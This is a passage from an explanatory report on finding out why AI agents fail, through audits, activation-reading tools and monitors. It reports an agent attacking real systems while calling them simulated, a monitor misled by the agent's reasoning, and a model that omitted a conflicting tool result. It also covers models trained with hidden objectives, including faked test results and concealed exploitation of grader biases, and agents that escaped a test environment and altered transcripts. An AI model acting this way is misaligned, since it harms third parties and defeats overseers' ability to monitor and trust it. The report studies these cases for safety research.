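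Favourable labels need the same scrutiny. The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Evidence that the company was real affected the result, since the model never stopped when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. But the outcome in the original transcript was unusually good, and a label such as "respects real-world limits" would have predicted the model's behaviour badly.

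The UK AI Security Institute investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and found a similar gap between what the model said and what it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

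In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already drawn a stronger conclusion, that the model's activations indicated it was aware some of its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. If so, "didn't realise it was breaking a rule" would be the wrong label for those actions, but the model's awareness wouldn't explain why it broke the rule.

An agent's stated reasons can also mislead a model that monitors transcripts for harmful behaviour. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Stated reasons may mislead human annotators in the same way. A team could have annotators label the agent's actions before showing them its reasoning and asking them to suggest a motive.

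## What internal evidence adds and where it stops

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes disregarded tool results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Annotators could reasonably label this "misread the tool result", "ignored the tool result" or "concealed the tool result".

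*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated what had happened by using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to translate the model's activations into text. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then used that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

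An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output, which is evidence that the model did not misread it. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the problem, influenced the answer more strongly. The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it left out 492. The system prompt had described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, which may have contributed to the omission.

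### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who have found the mechanism behind a model's right answers should be able to predict some of its wrong ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. In one task, PriceTag, the model must decide whether a price falls between two limits. Earlier research found that a model can do this by comparing the price with each limit separately.

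Huang and colleagues located the activations that carry the results of such steps. To predict whether the model would get a new question right, they used a method they call counterfactual simulation, copying these activations from the new run into runs on questions the model had already answered correctly. If the model was using its usual method on the new question, the copied activations should change the old answers in the way that method implies. The more often the old answers changed in this way, the more likely the new answer was to be right.

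They compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe, which they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
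| PriceTag | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| PriceTag | Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Choosing the right name to complete a sentence | Different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
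| Exam questions | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions | Distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

On familiar PriceTag questions, the ordinary probe did best. When the currency format changed, its score fell most of the way to chance, so it had probably learned something that correlated with right answers but didn't cause them. Counterfactual simulation held up much better, coming first in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and raising the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

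Internal evidence had no advantage on familiar exam questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them. This lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to explaining agent failures. Nobody has worked out the steps by which a model obeys an instruction such as "don't touch billing.py", so a failed run can't be checked against them. Even where the steps are known, a low score shows only that the run departed from them, not why.

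### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can discover something that researchers have trained a model to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams different kinds of access to a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found the objective. Success at this task in early work depended heavily on access to the training data, so the result doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often name, helped automated auditors of the same model only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents that had given the model its objective, so it may have worked mainly as a way of searching those documents.

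Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely admitted to the behaviour when asked. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

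The three best tools used only the target's behaviour. In each, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the target and returned all the responses to the investigator. The most successful tool had the target continue text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models with the most robust training against confessing.

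Part of the behavioural tools' advantage came from how the researchers built the models. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and a model trained that way may reproduce the description when asked to continue a text. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

The investigator also wasted good evidence of both kinds. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it labelled the behaviour sycophancy.

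In AuditBench, investigators try to identify what a model tends to do. The NLA researchers set a task closer to finding a cause. They used a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. It had learned from invented documents that the automated graders used in training share 52 biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to exploit many of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited grader errors, rather than just list the habits.

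According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA and no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA helped auditors connect odd habits to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Connecting habits to a cause is the harder part for an annotator too.

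The success rate is still low, and the researchers built the NLA from the audited model, so it started with some information about the invented documents. When auditors could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search the data from every stage, they mostly looked in the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate.

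### Matching the claim to the evidence

Evidence from inside a model can support claims of different strength. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort these claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". An association means that two things vary together. An intervention claim is about what happens when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself establish the next.

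Applied to the forbidden file, the ladder looks like this.

| Kind of claim | Question about the restriction on billing.py | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations differ between runs with and without the restriction? | A probe | Whether the model uses the difference |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often agents edit the file? | Patching or removal over many runs | Whether this explains the edit at turn forty |
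| Counterfactual | Would this agent have left the file alone at turn forty if those activations had been different? | The same moment rerun with only that change | Whether other failures have the same cause |

Researchers often describe one kind of evidence as another. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found strong signals of the user's gender inside a model while it was refusing to reveal it. This is good evidence that the information was present, but showing that the information caused the refusal would require an intervention.

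Findings from interventions may also fail to hold beyond the inputs tested. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proved unreliable on different inputs. In their view, such a result supports a claim about the tested prompts, not about "the" mechanism.

A cause label on one transcript is a counterfactual claim. For example, "lost context" implies that the agent would have left billing.py alone if it had retrieved the restriction. Joshi and colleagues consider most such claims unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning data in which researchers know what was varied.

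An engineer with the model's weights can repeat the same computation with one set of activations changed and see what the model would have done, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient a different treatment on the same day. The difficulty is knowing which change to the activations amounts to "retrieving the restriction".

### How probes and interventions can mislead

A small invented example shows how both methods can go wrong. Suppose three numbers inside a model, a, b and c, matter to a researcher studying the forbidden file, and the agent leaves the file alone whenever

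a + 2c > 0

With the restriction in the input, a and b are both 1. Without it, both are −1. In normal use, c is always 0.

A probe that reads b detects the restriction perfectly, although b has no effect on what the agent does. The information is in b because it arrived together with a, and no later part of the model uses it. The probe that detected clinical hazards in Basu and colleagues' study may have been picking up similarly unused information.

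Now suppose the researcher intervenes. The values (a, b, c) are (−1, −1, 0) in the run without the restriction and (1, 1, 0) in the run with it. The researcher has found a direction in which b and c rise together, and copies the second run's position along that direction into the first. The sum b + c must go from −1 to 1, so b and c each rise by 1, which gives (−1, 0, 1). The sum a + 2c is now 1, and the agent leaves the file alone.

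The intervention worked through c, which never varies in normal use. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ordinarily uses this direction to carry the restriction. Copying b and c separately would expose the mistake. If the researcher copies only b, the values are (−1, 1, 0) and the agent still edits the file. Copying only c changes nothing, because c is 0 in both runs.

Interventions on real models can also create new behaviour. One tool in AuditBench pushed the activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest. The models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's success rate was 22.3% with the tool and 35.5% without it. An agent questioned with this method could therefore falsely confess to knowingly breaking a rule.

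These problems are reasons to combine methods. If a probe finds the restriction, removing its representation causes the edit, and the model's normal runs vary along the same direction, the conclusion would be wrong only if all three methods misled at once. It also helps to compare the removal with a random change of the same size, because any large enough change may alter what a model does.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

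A circuit is a set of a model's components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the model and checking that the behaviour remains. Méloux and colleagues argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several circuits can pass such tests equally well. The results of these tests, like a transcript, can therefore fit several mechanisms.

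Interventions do narrow the choice of explanations. Suppose an agent leaves billing.py alone, and a researcher suspects that component P, component Q or both carry the restriction to the decision. Four explanations predict the same transcript but different results when the researcher removes a component.

| Explanation | Remove P | Remove Q | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P carries the restriction | Edits | Leaves the file alone | Edits |
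| Only Q carries it | Leaves the file alone | Edits | Edits |
| Either is enough | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone | Edits |
| Both are needed | Edits | Edits | Edits |

Rereading the transcript would not distinguish these explanations, but three interventions distinguish all of them. If either P or Q alone is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing P and a circuit containing Q both reproduce it. In that case the model has a backup, and further research would not show that only one of the circuits is real.

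Twenty components can be removed in more than a million combinations, and researchers can test only some of them. Later parts of a model may also compensate for a removal. Even a complete set of removals would not establish what P carries, which might be the prohibition or only the fact that the user mentioned billing.py. Telling these apart would require new inputs, such as a message that mentions the file without restricting it.

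Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The differences an investigator can detect depend on how they can interact with the object, and someone who can change a model's activations has many more ways to do so than someone who can only read a transcript. Internal access therefore reduces underdetermination but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers with complete access to the small networks that do clock arithmetic still disagree about whether those networks share one algorithm.

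Some of the remaining ambiguity comes from the tools. Barez and colleagues list instability as a problem with sparse autoencoders, since retraining one from a different random start can produce different features. An explanation built from those features may partly reflect the particular autoencoder used.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can often skip this step and study a network's own neurons, most of which he now considers understandable even in very large models. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers will make fewer arbitrary choices about what the parts are, but the backup in the example of P and Q will remain.

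### Closed weights, long runs and missing input

Most people who investigate agent failures cannot look inside the model, because the developers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights. Sometimes investigators can't rerun the model either. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

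*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. The agents had also looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and the investigators found small alterations in about 7% of those they evaluated. In such a case, investigators can use neither replay nor internal evidence, and they need to check even the transcripts.

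Long runs are hard to analyse even for a developer with full access. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe the activation at one token and one layer. Describing every token of a 100,000-token run at one layer would produce 50 million tokens to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

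Activation readings can easily miss the important part of a transcript. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the researchers sampled activations at only 50 random tokens per transcript and detected the suspicion less often than the model had stated it. An engineer could instead use replays to find the failing step, then examine the activations around it.

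Internal evidence is also of little help in identifying causes in the harness. If a summary omitted the restriction on billing.py, a probe at turn forty would correctly show that the restriction was absent, but an engineer who had not read the input log might conclude that the model had forgotten it.

### Putting activations into words

Several groups are trying to make activations easier to read. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models can recover a secret word that the other model has learned not to output.

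The questions can influence the answers, as they can with a human witness. When the NLA researchers trained their own activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. An NLA receives no question about the activation, so it has less to guess from. It consists of two models, one that writes a description of an activation and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

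share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but a description can score well without being true. Many descriptions contained false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were right more often than names and details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

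Researchers can check a statement about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for a statement about what the model was thinking. The model that writes these statements might also, like an annotator, infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for indirect support by checking whether signs of suspicion in the descriptions changed when the model's belief that it was being tested should have changed. These signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and they tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something like suspicion, but not that they measure its strength.

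The researchers also had to decide which descriptions counted as suspicion, so they wrote rules for a model to apply and checked its answers against their own on 186 descriptions. The model agreed with them 97% of the time. This step was itself text annotation, so it raises the usual questions about agreement and validity.

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and in one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Without this evidence, an annotator might have blamed the word "vodka".

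They began to suspect the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples confirmed the cause, but the descriptions had suggested where to look, which labels on the transcript probably would not have done.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this kind of work over a complete account of how models compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team is focusing on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why models misbehaved. He also expects transcripts to become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic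 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
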